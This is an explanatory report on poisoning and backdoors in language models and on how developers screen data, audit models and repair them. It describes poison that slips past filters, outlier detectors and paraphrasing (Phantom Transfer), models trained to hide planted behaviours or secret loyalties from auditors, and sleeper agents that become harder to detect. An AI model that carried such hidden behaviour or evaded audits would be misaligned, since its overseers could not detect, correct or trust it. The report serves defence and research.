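This is weak evidence for a deliberate attack. An attacker would have to keep replacing much of the human text in the corpus over several generations, while a developer could go on using older crawls. Text isn't harmful just because a model wrote it. Olmo 3's developers generated a lot of model-written text on purpose, and the vaccine articles did damage because they were false. An attacker who floods the web with model-written text could add to a problem that developers already face, but Mohri and colleagues consider it unclear whether the growth of such text will harm models at all.

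### How much text general degradation would take

Suppose an attacker wants to poison 1% of a corpus of 15 trillion tokens with documents as long as those in the 250-document experiment:

0.01 × 15,000,000,000,000 = 150,000,000,000 tokens

150,000,000,000 ÷ 1,680 ≈ 89,000,000 documents

That is about 357,000 times as many documents as the simple backdoor needed. At the price of the vaccine articles, writing them would cost about $750,000, which a state or a large company could easily afford. Placing them would be harder. A comment as long as those Graf and colleagues used has about 50 tokens, so the attacker would need 3 billion comments to survive. If each had a 0.13% chance of surviving, that would take more than 2 trillion attempts. The attacker could publish whole websites instead, but those are easier to block.

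Even if the attack succeeded, 1% might achieve very little, given that 5% random noise raised the loss by only 0.2%.

Quality filters further increase the amount of text an attacker must publish. One widely used pipeline kept only 2.1% of the web text that Mohri and colleagues put through it. If poison passed at that rate, the attacker would have to publish about 7 trillion tokens for 150 billion to survive. But strict filtering can also help the attacker by removing competing text. If poison makes up 0.1% of a crawl and passes 20% of the time, while ordinary pages pass 2% of the time, its share rises to about 1%. However, text that passes easily is usually fluent and varied, so it teaches the model good language and can do harm mainly through its claims.

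Removing duplicates stops an attacker from filling the training data with a million copies of the same page. It works less well against text added to other people's pages, such as comments. Graf and colleagues added a filter for duplicate documents to their simulation and found that it made no difference, since each comment was on a different page.

Measurement during training is probably the greatest obstacle for an attacker. Developers regularly check the loss on clean text and test checkpoints on benchmarks, so a large drop in quality would lead them to investigate and perhaps resume from an earlier checkpoint with different data. A small drop might look like an ordinary disappointing run. Loss alone can also mislead. Ru and colleagues found that 5% noise concentrated in a narrow range of tokens gave a lower loss on clean text than uniform noise, yet average accuracy on the four tasks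 fell to 69.8%. The fall appeared with only one of the two kinds of classifier they tried.

### Which aim a saboteur could afford

Planting a falsehood about a little-discussed subject probably takes few documents, perhaps a few thousand that make it into the training data, and ordinary benchmarks may not detect it. Changing a model's answers about a well-known fact should take many more, and post-training may undo the change. On present evidence, poisoning the public web looks like an impractical way to make a large model worse at everything. An insider or a supplier who controls a late stage of training has a better chance, but also a high risk of discovery.

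The largest gap in the evidence concerns fluent text or code that is wrong about many subjects at once. Mohri and colleagues consider false material that looks like good material the most likely to do harm. They expect a model to learn the wrong capital of France from enough false examples, but they did not train a model to test this. None of the experiments on general degradation described here used such material, so the results on noise and tweets are a poor guide to how much of it an attacker would need.

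The missing experiment on single falsehoods is simpler. Researchers could train models of several sizes, independently varying the number of false and true documents about an invented subject, and test the models before and after full post-training. The results would show whether F ÷ (F + T) is a reasonable guide, and how many accurate documents a firm would need on the web to protect its reputation.

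## Screening and tracking data before training

How many poisoned documents end up in a corpus depends on the developer as well as the attacker. A developer would normally start with the easiest steps, which rely on records and simple comparisons: recording where each document came from, checking that nobody has altered it, limiting how much any one source can contribute, and removing near-duplicates. The developer would then filter the remaining documents for quality and content, and finally search for statistical outliers. These later steps work only if the poison looks or behaves roughly as the developer expects.

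### Provenance and hashes

Provenance is a record of where each piece of data came from and who has changed it. In *AI Data Security* (2025), the US National Security Agency and five other government agencies from the United States, Britain, Australia and New Zealand recommend keeping this record in an append-only ledger, where staff can add entries but not remove them. If somebody crops an image or corrects a passage, the new version gets its own entry, and the person who made the change signs it cryptographically. The developer checks the database's certificate before each training run. If the check fails, the agencies advise stopping the run and auditing the whole database.

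A ledger can expose tampering if the hash stored with each entry also covers the entry before it:

hash of entry n = H(contents of entry n, hash of entry n − 1)

H is the hash function. Changing entry 500 changes its hash, so entry 501 no longer matches, and a forger has to rewrite every later entry to hide the change. The developer can detect even a full rewrite by comparing the latest hash with a copy kept where the forger cannot reach it.

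If a supplier or website turns out to be hostile, provenance records help the developer remove everything that came from it and find out which models have already trained on that data, but the records don't keep poisoned data out.

Hash checks at download deal with the expired domains described earlier. The NSA also advises people who publish lists of links to download the linked data again periodically and remove or flag anything that has changed. But a hash only shows that a file hasn't changed since someone computed the hash, so a file that was poisoned from the start will pass. An ordinary web crawl also has no trusted earlier version to compare with, and web pages change constantly for innocent reasons. Hashes therefore protect crawled text only after the developer saves it.

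### Limits on sources, and near-duplicates

A developer can cap the number of documents it takes from any one website. If it accepts at most 10 from each domain that has no track record, an attacker who needs 250 documents to plant a simple backdoor must run at least 25 domains, which might cost a few hundred dollars a year. An attacker who tries to degrade the model generally by filling 1% of a corpus of 15 trillion tokens needs about 89 million documents, and therefore 8.9 million domains. A cap is thus a weak defence against a simple backdoor but a strong one against general degradation. It does little against comments on other people's pages, since each comment can be on a different, well-established site.

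A stricter rule is to accept a claim only if several sources agree. In NSA's example, a developer trusts an image and its caption only when the pair appears on many different websites. The developer has to count the websites before removing duplicates, and fifty sites run by one publisher should count as one source. The rule discards knowledge that few people have written about. Requiring five sources, for instance, would remove much of the medical genetics in the search by Mohri and colleagues.

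Near-duplicates appear when an attacker writes one text and publishes it many times with small changes. To find them, software typically breaks each document into short overlapping runs of words and compares the sets:

similarity = runs found in both documents ÷ runs found in at least one

Comparing every pair in a corpus of a billion documents would take about 5 × 10^17 comparisons. A method called MinHash avoids this by giving each document a short list of numbers, constructed so that any position in two documents' lists matches with a probability equal to their similarity, s. The software divides each list into b bands of r numbers and compares two documents fully only if at least one band is identical:

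P(full comparison) = 1 − (1 − s^r)^b

With 20 bands of 5 numbers each, the software has a 99.96% chance of comparing two documents with a similarity of 0.8, and about a 5% chance if their similarity is 0.3.

Searching for near-duplicates works well against copied text, but a language model can cheaply write documents that have little wording in common. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* used a model to write its successful poison from combinations of 10,000 topics and 50 styles. Two such documents would share the trigger and the command but probably little else, so the search would likely miss them.

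### Filters, and why a 99% catch rate can mislead

Filters range from simple rules to language models that check each document for suspicious content. They can remove crude poison such as gibberish, but US agencies are cautious about how much more they can catch. NSA calls filtering at web scale "a best-effort endeavor" and says it is not yet practical to prescribe exact methods. The US standards institute NIST (2025) also warns in its taxonomy of attacks that finding poison in a large corpus may be very difficult.

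Nelson and colleagues, who attacked the SpamBayes filter in 2008, also introduced an early defence that does not require defining what poison looks like. It trains a model with and without each item, and discards the item if it lowers accuracy. This is practical for a small spam filter but not for a billion documents. It would also miss most backdoors, because a backdoored model is as accurate as before when the trigger is absent.

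Suppose a corpus contains a billion documents, 250 of them poisoned. A filter catches 99% of the poison and wrongly flags 0.1% of the good documents:

good documents discarded = 999,999,750 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000,000

poisoned documents left = 250 × 0.01 = 2.5

Only about one flagged document in 4,000 contains poison, so checking them by hand would be a poor use of time. The developer can instead discard them all, losing a thousandth of its corpus, which it can easily spare. Two or three poisoned documents remain, far fewer than the 100 that failed to plant the gibberish backdoor.

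The weak point is the 99%. Somebody measured it on poison they already had, and it applies only to documents like those. If the attacker writes documents that the filter cannot distinguish from good ones, it will flag them at the same rate as good ones:

poisoned documents left = 250 × 0.999 ≈ 249.75

The filter works exactly as before, but almost all of the poison remains. Making the filter stricter doesn't help, because the developer would have to discard half of the corpus to remove half of this poison.

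The agent backdoor showed how an attacker might evade screening. Poison written as sample conversations follows a recognisable format, so a filter can look for it. The poison that worked best was ordinary technical prose, which leaves "no templates for a defender to filter on" (*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*). A filter could search for commands that download and run a script, but it would also remove many genuine installation guides.

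A developer can estimate its filter's catch rates by inserting harmless test documents of several kinds and counting how many of each kind the filter removes. It should plan around the lowest rate rather than the average, because an attacker can choose which kind to write. The test covers only the kinds of poison that the developer thought of.

### Looking for statistical outliers

Outlier methods flag training items that differ from the rest, so the defender does not need an example of the poison. Two of the best-known methods, both from 2018, use a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes an input. The defender must therefore first train a model on the suspect data or use an existing one.

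Activation clustering was designed for classifiers. Suppose an attacker has put stickers on pictures of stop signs and labelled them "speed limit". The defender trains a classifier on the data, collects its activations for every picture with that label, and divides them into two clusters. The classifier gives real speed-limit signs and stickered stop signs the same label, but for different reasons, so their activations tend to form separate clusters. If one cluster is much smaller, the defender examines it. The method assumes that the poison activates the model differently from clean data, and that there is enough poison to form a cluster.

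Spectral signatures give each item a score:

score = [(a − ā) · v]²

Here a is the item's activations written as a list of numbers, ā is the average for all items with the same label, and v is the direction in which the activations vary most. The defender removes the items with the highest scores. This works if the poison causes much of the variation along v. Suppose poison makes up a fraction ε of the items, its average lies at a distance d from the clean average, and ordinary items have a variance of at most σ² in any direction. The gap between the two groups adds a variance of:

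ε(1 − ε)d²

For the poison to stand out clearly, this should be larger than σ², so d should exceed σ ÷ √[ε(1 − ε)]. The table shows how far the poison would have to be from the clean data.

| Poisoned share of the data | Distance needed, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 |
| 10% | 3.3 |
| 1% | 10 |
| 250 documents in a billion | 2,000 |

Poisoned data is not realistically going to lie two thousand standard deviations from clean data, so the method is of little use for finding 250 documents in a whole pretraining corpus. Dividing the corpus by source or subject would help if the poison were concentrated in one part. The required distance also rises as the poisoned share approaches 100%, because hardly any clean data is left for comparison.

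This agrees with the evidence NIST reviewed, in which removing outliers works better when poison makes up a fairly large share of the data and less well against stealthy attacks. Researchers designed most of these methods for image classifiers and triggers that always look the same. Both activation clustering and spectral signatures failed against a backdoor in a malware detector, where the attacker had left every label correct. NIST also cites a more general result that nobody can distinguish a backdoor from a natural feature of the data without some assumption about the attack. A large web corpus contains many small, odd groups of documents, such as chess notation or parish registers, which may well score higher than the poison.

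Some defences guarantee protection against a limited number of poisoned documents. One method in NIST's review divides the data into separate parts, trains a model on each and takes a majority vote. Each poisoned document can affect only one model, so 250 documents can change at most 250 votes. If all the models would otherwise agree, using more than 500 of them ensures that the poisoned documents cannot change the result. Training that many models may be feasible for a small classifier, but developers are unlikely to pretrain that many large language models.

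### Phantom Transfer

Phantom Transfer is an attack on fine-tuning data that hides a preference in examples that never mention it. It builds on subliminal learning, in which one model picks up a trait from another by training on text unrelated to that trait. In a 2025 experiment by Cloud and colleagues, models developed a preference for owls after training on strings of numbers. The German answers described earlier, which Clarke and colleagues produced with lists of numbers, are another example.

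Subliminal learning seemed hard to use as an attack because it usually failed unless both models had started from the same base model, and because strings of random numbers would look strange in a real dataset. In *Phantom Transfer*, published in February 2026, Draganov and colleagues found a way around both problems. They had a model with an instilled preference write short answers to everyday requests, then removed every answer that seemed to refer to the preferred subject. The remaining answers looked like a dataset for teaching a model to be brief.

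They fine-tuned four models on the results: GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 Mini, Gemma-3-12B and OLMo-2-13B. The preferred subjects were Catholicism, Joseph Stalin, Ronald Reagan and the United Kingdom. They then asked each model 50 versions of a question about its favourites and counted how often it named the preferred subject. Models trained on clean data almost never did. The attack worked in nearly all combinations, including when Google's Gemma wrote the data and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 trained on it. The main exception was data that GPT-4.1 wrote in favour of Stalin, perhaps because that model would not adopt the preference. In three other models, from Google, Meta and Alibaba, success ranged from 6% to 96%.

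Draganov and colleagues tested 11 treatments of the data, though one of them only removed 10% of the examples at random, for comparison. The other ten were:

- Word frequencies. Two versions of a filter removed examples with unusually common words. One compared them with an ordinary dataset, and the other with a clean version of the same data.
- A language model as judge. In one version, the judge had to work out what was suspicious. In the other, it knew the preferred subject and how the attack worked.
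- Paraphrasing. Another model rewrote every answer.
- Outliers. Activation clustering, spectral signatures and two similar methods examined embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of each example.
- A classifier. It had trained on real examples of the poison, which a defender would not normally have.

The table gives the attack success rate for GPT-4.1 Mini after some of these treatments.

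| Treatment of the data | Catholicism | Reagan | Stalin | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random removal of 10% | 66% | 78% | 59% | 36% |
| Word frequencies, compared with clean version | 68% | 84% | 57% | 34% |
| Judge that knew the attack | 46% | 68% | 55% | 32% |
| Paraphrasing | 32% | 24% | 22% | 52% |
| Activation clustering | 56% | 64% | 49% | 30% |
| Spectral signatures | 72% | 78% | 65% | 36% |
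| Classifier trained on poison | 34% | 56% | 0% | 36% |

With only 50 questions per figure, differences of a few points mean little. But paraphrasing clearly helped, cutting the average from about 60% to 33% in this model and from 57% to 39% in GPT-4.1. Draganov and colleagues call such reductions marginal, which seems too dismissive, but paraphrasing doesn't solve the problem if the attack still works a third of the time.

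The word-frequency filter and both versions of the judge each flagged at most 6% of the poisoned examples. The less informed judge flagged at most 1.2% of them, but 7.8% of a clean dataset. Yet the same judge and the same kind of filter caught every poisoned example in a conventional backdoor dataset, where a strange phrase made the poison easy to identify. The filter in the worked example above also performs well on familiar poison but no better than chance on a new kind.

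It is unclear what carries the preference. Draganov and colleagues suspect subtle habits of wording and framing that many models associate with the subject. This would explain why the preference can survive paraphrasing, and it would fit the finding that open-ended requests worked better. Training on 5,000 answers to very open requests had a success rate above 50%, compared with less than 20% for 5,000 answers to moderately open ones. But they were puzzled that when they altered a model's activations so that it openly favoured the subject, training on its answers usually transferred the preference less well.

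### The conditions of the attack, and what audits caught

In the main experiments, every example in the fine-tuning set came from the biased model. This makes the failure of the outlier methods less surprising, because they detect a poisoned minority by comparing it with a clean majority, and these datasets had no clean majority. The methods might do better against a smaller share of the same poison, but the attack's strength depended on that share, so it would be weaker too. The attack therefore suits a contractor or the owner of a dataset on a public hub, not someone who can only slip a few documents into a web crawl.

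The experiments covered preferences and short answers, so they do not show that an attacker could hide a harmful skill, such as writing insecure code, in the same way. Draganov and colleagues also did not test training with rewards or check whether human reviewers would notice something the software missed.

Tracking where data came from may work better here than inspecting it. A developer that knows an outside supplier's model wrote the answers can keep the requests and have a model it trusts write new answers from scratch. That should remove the preference, because the poison is in the answers. Replacing the answers would not be enough against the password-triggered version of the attack, in which the biased model had also reworded the requests. In that version, half of 50,000 examples were poisoned, and models favoured Catholicism mainly when the prompt mentioned Reagan. The effect persisted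 after both paraphrasing and screening by the judge that had been told about the attack.

Draganov and colleagues then audited the finished models by asking about their favourites and loyalties and having a second model judge whether something was wrong. The second model flagged the pro-Reagan models in every test, compared with 30% of tests for a clean model, but it identified a planted preference in at most 60% of tests. For the password-triggered version, it flagged the poisoned Gemma-3 in 80% of tests, compared with 10% for the clean model. It flagged the other three poisoned models in at most 20% of tests, and it did not identify a backdoor in any of the four. An automated auditor that held longer conversations did not reliably distinguish poisoned models from clean ones for either type of poisoning.

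### What official guidance and the law require

The American guidance is voluntary. In *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) encourages defence contractors, federal agencies, owners of national security systems and operators of critical infrastructure to review the data-security sheet it wrote with NSA. NIST also describes its taxonomy as voluntary guidance.

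NSA's sheet says that an organisation that lacks the resources to check web-crawled data properly should not use it until there is some system for establishing trust in it. It also says that organisations using another company's model should ask for certification that the training data contained no known compromised data. A supplier that never looked for poison could honestly sign this, because it would not know of any. Where possible, NSA also asks for evidence of how the supplier filtered its data, with test results, which would be more useful.

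The NSA recommends adding enough clean data to outnumber a small amount of poison, so that the model "forgets" the poison. This may help against a planted falsehood, but the 250-document experiment, published five months later, suggests that it does little against a simple backdoor.

Article 15(5) of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be resilient against outsiders who try to change how they behave. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning. The article does not specify a method or a required detection rate, so providers have to judge which of the steps above are appropriate to the risk.

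The duty does not apply yet because a 2026 regulation known as the Digital Omnibus on AI amended the European Union's AI Act to postpone Article 15, without changing the article's wording. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, stand-alone high-risk systems in fields such as employment, education and biometrics must comply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Those built into regulated products have until 2 August 2028. The EU may also limit the requirement for some of these products if other EU safety law already gives equivalent protection, and the European Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify which.

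Article 15(5) covers a high-risk system built on a general-purpose model, but not the model itself. The amended Act requires the model's supplier to agree in writing what information and technical access it will give the system's provider so that the provider can comply. A company that builds a recruitment tool on another firm's model could use that agreement to ask where the training data came from and how the supplier screened it.

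## Testing a trained model for poison and repairing it

Screening training data misses some poison, and a firm that downloads a finished model usually cannot screen the data, so the model itself needs to be examined. The available methods depend on the examiner's access. Anyone can test a model with prompts through a chat window. Examining its weights requires the model files, and some repairs also require the original training data or saved checkpoints.

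### Why ordinary benchmarks miss a backdoor

As with the bank's forged payslips, routine tests miss a backdoor because a tester who does not know the trigger will not include it. Attackers also try to leave the model's ordinary performance unchanged. Fendley and colleagues list performance on clean inputs among the standard measures of an attack, because a drop would raise suspicion. A clean model and one with a well-made backdoor should therefore both score normally on a benchmark.

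A useful test has to narrow the search for the trigger, because there are too many possible triggers to find the right one by random guessing. Many language models have a vocabulary of more than 32,000 tokens, which allows about 3 × 10^22 different five-token triggers. Trying them all at a million guesses a second would take about a billion years.

### Questioning the model

A model audit searches a trained model for hidden behaviours. To compare audit methods, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026, *AuditBench*) made 56 versions of a 70-billion-parameter model, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained the models not to disclose these behaviours. An AI agent then questioned each model and made ten guesses about its planted behaviour, and the audit succeeded if any guess was right.

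| Tools available to the auditor | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, with the model continuing plain text | 58.0% |
| Chat, with the model writing the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Chat, with the auditor writing the start of the model's answers | 51.6% |

In the last three rows, another model wrote many varied prompts for the auditor. When the auditor had to write its own, the same techniques did no better than ordinary chat.

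Having the model write the user's messages can reveal what was in its training data. One planted behaviour was to give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, an AI company. Ordinary chat rarely uncovered it. When the auditor had the model write users' messages, the model produced messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the auditor identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

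These techniques worked much less well on models that had learned their behaviour from sample conversations and then received stronger training not to admit it. Audits of those models succeeded 22.2% of the time on average, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points. The auditor had to make ten guesses every time, so the results do not show how often it would flag a clean model as poisoned. Many of the behaviours appeared in everyday conversation, which makes them easier to find than a backdoor with a rare trigger.

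In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) tested something closer to a backdoor. They trained models with 1.5 billion to 32 billion parameters to encourage violence that would benefit a particular politician, but only when the user already held extreme views in that politician's favour. The models did this in about 70% of suitable conversations. None of five questioning techniques exposed the loyalty when the auditor did not know the politician's name, even if the auditor knew what kind of user would trigger it. When the auditor knew the name, the best technique exposed the loyalty in 17% of attempts.

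The auditor could try many names and conditions, but testing 100 possible beneficiaries under 100 possible conditions, with 20 conversations for each pair, would take 200,000 conversations. The auditor would also need clean models for comparison. When Lamerton and Roger gave an automated auditor both the name and the condition, the smallest clean model produced answers that looked loyal in 70% of audits, more often than the poisoned model of the same size.

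### Searching for triggers

Trigger search tries to reconstruct the input that sets off a backdoor. In an image classifier, software can start with a random patch δ and adjust it to minimise:

loss(model's answer to image + δ, suspected target label) + λ × size of δ

The constant λ penalises large patches. If a tiny patch makes the classifier label almost any image "speed limit", while every other label needs a large patch, the classifier may have a backdoor.

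*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports on TrojAI, a research programme that US intelligence agencies began in 2020. Teams built detectors, and the organisers tested them on models the teams had not seen. Trigger search was arguably the most successful approach, but it required a lot of computing. Reese and colleagues consider traditional methods infeasible for today's largest language models, because these models accept too many possible inputs and can have subtle triggers, such as an idea rather than a phrase.

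Clean models can also have weaknesses that resemble backdoors. If most of the cows in a classifier's training images are on grass, the classifier may label anything on grass a cow, and a trigger search may wrongly flag grass as a backdoor trigger. Finding a working trigger therefore does not prove that anyone planted it.

Researchers at Microsoft found a way to narrow the search in language models. The scanner that Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe works in four steps:

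1. It gives the model only the formatting markers that normally come before a user's message. The model often continues with text memorised during fine-tuning, including poisoned examples. The scanner repeats this with 510 settings to get varied output.
2. It looks for strings that recur in the output.
3. It scores pieces of those strings as possible triggers.
4. It adds the ten best candidates to ordinary questions and checks whether the answers change sharply.

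The score in the third step is:

score = γ × attention to the candidate + δ × entropy of the answer + ζ × log-probability of the normal answer

Here γ, δ and ζ are weights for the three parts, and a low score is suspicious. Attention measures how much the model draws on the candidate trigger when it processes the question. Entropy measures how unpredictable the answer is. A backdoor that always produces the same sentence tends to lower all three parts, because the model largely ignores the question, the answer becomes predictable, and the normal answer becomes unlikely.

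The scanner identified 36 of 41 models with a fixed-sentence backdoor (88%) and 5 of 6 with a backdoor for writing insecure code. It flagged none of the 13 clean models, but with so few tested, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 21% at 95% confidence. A company that scanned 1,000 clean downloads might get anywhere from zero to about 200 false alarms.

The scanner does not always need the exact trigger. In the smallest models, with 270 million parameters, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could train a model to ignore inexact triggers.

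The scanner fails if the model does not repeat enough of its poisoned data. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviours in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) found only weak signs of memorised poison in their own backdoored model. Bullwinkel and colleagues also assumed that the attacker had planted the backdoor by fine-tuning. The scanner's first step uses formatting markers from that stage, so the scanner may work less well on a backdoor that a model learned from 250 web pages.

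The search does not require knowing what the backdoor does, but the fourth step used different checks for fixed sentences and insecure code. An agent that runs a hidden command would probably need another check. Microsoft recommends the scanner as one of several defences and notes that it needs the model files, so a customer with only online access to a model cannot use it.

### Examining weights and activations

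Weight analysis compares statistics of a suspect model's weights with those of models known to be clean or poisoned. It is quick because the tester does not have to run the model. According to Reese and colleagues, it worked best on small models with good reference sets and became much less effective on large ones.

TrojAI scored detectors by ROC-AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen poisoned model looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Four teams scored 1 on the programme's official set of language models, in which every backdoor worked more than 95% of the time. The evaluators then ran the same detectors on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, and some scores fell substantially, in the worst case to about 0.5. An attacker who can try a trigger many times may accept a less reliable backdoor if it is harder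 to find.

A model's activations can show whether an input contains a trigger. A linear probe averages the activations for triggered inputs and for clean ones, then checks which average a new input's activations are closer to. In 40 TrojAI models, the probes had a median ROC-AUC of 0.993. They averaged only 0.865 when training had placed the planted response at a random point after the trigger rather than immediately after it. These figures are somewhat inflated because the evaluators used the layer with the best test score for each backdoor. More importantly, building the probes required examples containing the trigger, which a defender usually does not have.

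Haselhorst and colleagues avoid that requirement. They take a public model that they assume is clean and fine-tune it to reproduce the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The copy should learn the suspect's normal behaviour but not its backdoor, because the prompts almost never contain the trigger. They then give both models a wider range of prompts and calculate:

suspicion score = sum over layers of ‖suspect's activations − copy's activations‖

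In one test, the backdoor was triggered by obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter. Prompts with the trigger scored 40 standard deviations above ordinary ones, and related prompts without it scored about 3 above. An auditor who sees several Harry Potter prompts among the highest scores can start asking the model about the books.

The method ranks prompts, so it does not by itself show whether a model is poisoned, and Haselhorst and colleagues report ranking scores rather than rates of missed backdoors and false alarms. It also needs test prompts reasonably close to the trigger. The researchers had asked for some groups of related prompts to be included in their test set because they expected any large collection to contain them. Few natural prompts resemble a meaningless string, so an auditor might not recognise such a trigger from the top of the list.

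Access to a model's internals does not always help an auditor. In tests by Sheshadri and colleagues, tools for reading or changing activations raised the average success rate on the easiest models from 40.2% to 46.9%, but the best tools for questioning models did better. One tool that pushed models towards honesty lowered the overall success rate to 22.3%, because the models often reported faults they did not have and the auditor investigated those instead.

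### The proof that some backdoors are undetectable

Better tests cannot solve the problem completely. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved two results about a dishonest supplier that trains a model for a customer.

One result applies to a customer who can only question the model. The supplier adds a hidden check for a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce:

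answer to x = the supplier's choice, if x contains a valid signature; otherwise, the original model's answer

Finding an input that reveals the backdoor then requires forging a signature. If that takes 2^128 attempts, a billion guesses a second since the beginning of the universe would cover about one trillionth of them. The proof works for any classifier, provided that secure digital signatures exist, an assumption that trust in software updates also rests on. However, someone who can read the weights might find the part that checks signatures.

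The other result is stronger but covers only certain simple networks. In the main construction, a network begins with random weights and then trains honestly. The supplier draws those weights from a distribution that looks normal but contains a secret pattern. Even a customer with the finished weights and all the training data cannot efficiently distinguish this network from a clean one, assuming that a particular mathematical problem is as hard as cryptographers believe. (The problem, continuous learning with errors, is related to those behind some modern encryption.)

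Testing is still useful in practice despite both results. The proofs show only that a supplier can build some undetectable backdoors, and the scanner found most of the backdoors it was designed for. In both constructions, the attacker controls how the model is built. Someone who only publishes web pages cannot choose the model's initial weights or install a signature check. They would have to teach the model the check through examples, and models in the fine-tuning experiments described earlier struggled to learn a trigger that required just ten strings at once. The proof about reading weights also does not cover the large language models in use today. But a clean test does not guarantee that a model from an untrusted supplier is free of backdoors.

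### Tracing a bad output to its training data

Once testing has revealed a bad behaviour, the developer needs to know which documents caused it. The easiest method is to search the corpus for the trigger or for phrases from the output. This works for a copied falsehood or a fixed trigger, but not if another model has reworded the text, or if the poisoned documents never mention the subject they target, as in Phantom Transfer.

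A more general method estimates each document's influence on the output. It uses the same dot product as the earlier calculation of how clean training affects a backdoor:

influence of document z on output y ≈ Σ η × (g_z · g_y)

The sum runs over saved checkpoints, η is again the learning rate, and g_z and g_y are the gradients for the document z and the output y. A large positive value means training on z made y more likely.

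Calculating one document's gradient takes about as much computing as training on it once, so scoring a whole pretraining corpus at a single checkpoint would take roughly as much as pretraining. A developer would normally use a text search to select candidates first. Scoring 100,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each would involve about 0.003% as many tokens as Olmo 3's pretraining.

The estimate can be wrong, particularly when many documents have similar effects. The developer can check it by training two copies from an early checkpoint, one with the suspected documents and one without. If only the first copy develops the behaviour, those documents probably caused it. This doesn't show whether someone planted them.

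### Removing the behaviour

The cheapest repair is to train the model further on clean data, which costs about as much as an ordinary fine-tuning run. Earlier experiments showed that this removes some backdoors and leaves others almost intact. TrojAI teams also tried stronger methods, including a promising one called Selective Amnesia. It briefly trains a classifier on wrong labels to make it forget, then restores its normal abilities with clean data. Reese and colleagues still call complete removal an unsolved problem, because some of the backdoor may remain and stronger methods can damage the model's other abilities.

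Unlearning targets a particular behaviour. If the developer knows the trigger, it can fine-tune the model on examples that pair the trigger with normal answers. This may take only hundreds or thousands of examples, but it can go wrong if the developer guesses the trigger wrong. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that when Hubinger and colleagues trained their "sleeper agents" against attempts to provoke bad behaviour, the backdoors became harder to detect. The model may learn to behave normally when it sees the tester's guesses and still respond to the real trigger.

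Developers might instead switch off the part of the model that carries the backdoor. *LLM Forensics* (2026) tested this on models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German when a trigger appeared. It decomposed the models' activations into separate features, some of which identified triggered prompts almost perfectly. These features did not necessarily control the response, but removing certain others suppressed the switch. A developer should therefore check that removing a feature changes the behaviour, rather than rely on the feature being active when the trigger appears.

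If the poison entered at a known point, the developer can resume training from an earlier checkpoint without the bad data. For Olmo 3, post-training took about 9 of the 56 days. If each day cost the same, repeating all of post-training would cost about $440,000 of the $2.75 million total.

A checkpoint is less useful when the poison is spread through pretraining. If 250 poisoned documents are scattered at random, the first appears, on average, only 0.4% of the way through the run, so almost no checkpoint is clean. A developer could risk resuming from 40% of the way through, when the model has seen about 100 of them, because 100 documents were not enough to plant the simple gibberish backdoor. But a different behaviour might need less poison, and the partly poisoned model might learn the backdoor more easily if a few poisoned documents remain in the rest of the training data.

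Retraining from the start is the surest repair, but also the most expensive. For Olmo 3 it would mean repeating the whole training run, and retraining a leading commercial model would cost far more. It works only if the developer has removed the poison from the training data, because otherwise the new model may learn the same backdoor.

When the developer knows the trigger, it can test a repair by giving the model many triggered prompts. If the behaviour never appears in n independent tries, then with about 95% confidence:

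true success rate < 3 ÷ n

A tester needs about 4,300 tries without a success to rule out a rate as low as 0.07%, which the agent backdoor reached with 2,500 poisoned documents. The tester should include variants of the trigger, repeat the test after any further fine-tuning, and check that the model has kept its normal abilities. If nobody knows the trigger, these tests can't show that the repair worked, and the developer has to rely on knowing that the poisoned data is gone, which requires good records.

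### Forethought's case for recording all training data

Forethought, a research organisation, argues tentatively that AI companies should keep tamper-proof records of everything their models train on. It is most concerned about an attacker who gives a model a secret loyalty once AI can do expert-level AI research. Such a model might help train its successors and pass the loyalty on to them. The attacker could be a foreign state, an employee or another AI system.

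The argument is that an attacker can choose any trigger and keep it secret, while an auditor who sees only the finished model has to find it. If the company records all the data, the attacker must also get the poison past inspection, and the company can search for it later if an audit raises suspicion. Forethought wants companies to combine these records with audits and with controls that stop anyone from replacing a deployed model. It expects audits and controls alone to be insufficient in the long run.

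Lamerton and Roger's experiment gives this some support. Questioning failed to expose the secret loyalty, but another model found poison when it checked 100 random training examples for anything concerning. When 12.5% of the data was poisoned, five of the seven examples with the highest concern rating were poisoned. When 3.1% was poisoned, one of the three highest-rated examples was. These counts are very small, and the check probably missed more than half of the poison in each sample. If only 250 documents in a billion were poisoned, a random sample of 100 would almost certainly contain none.

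A complete record can still contain poison that nobody recognises, as Phantom Transfer showed and as Lamerton and Roger warn. Forethought also suggests that an attacker with access to a partly trained model might use it to design data that looks innocent. In both cases the record would not prevent the attack, but it would help the company trace and remove the poisoned data after someone discovered the problem.

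Records of the data also do not protect against changes to the training process. In the stronger construction by Goldwasser and colleagues, the attacker leaves the training data clean and tampers with the initial weights. A company would also have to record the code, the random numbers and the order of the data, so that someone else could repeat at least part of the training and compare the results. An insider who controls both the training system and its log could falsify the record unless a separate team keeps a copy.

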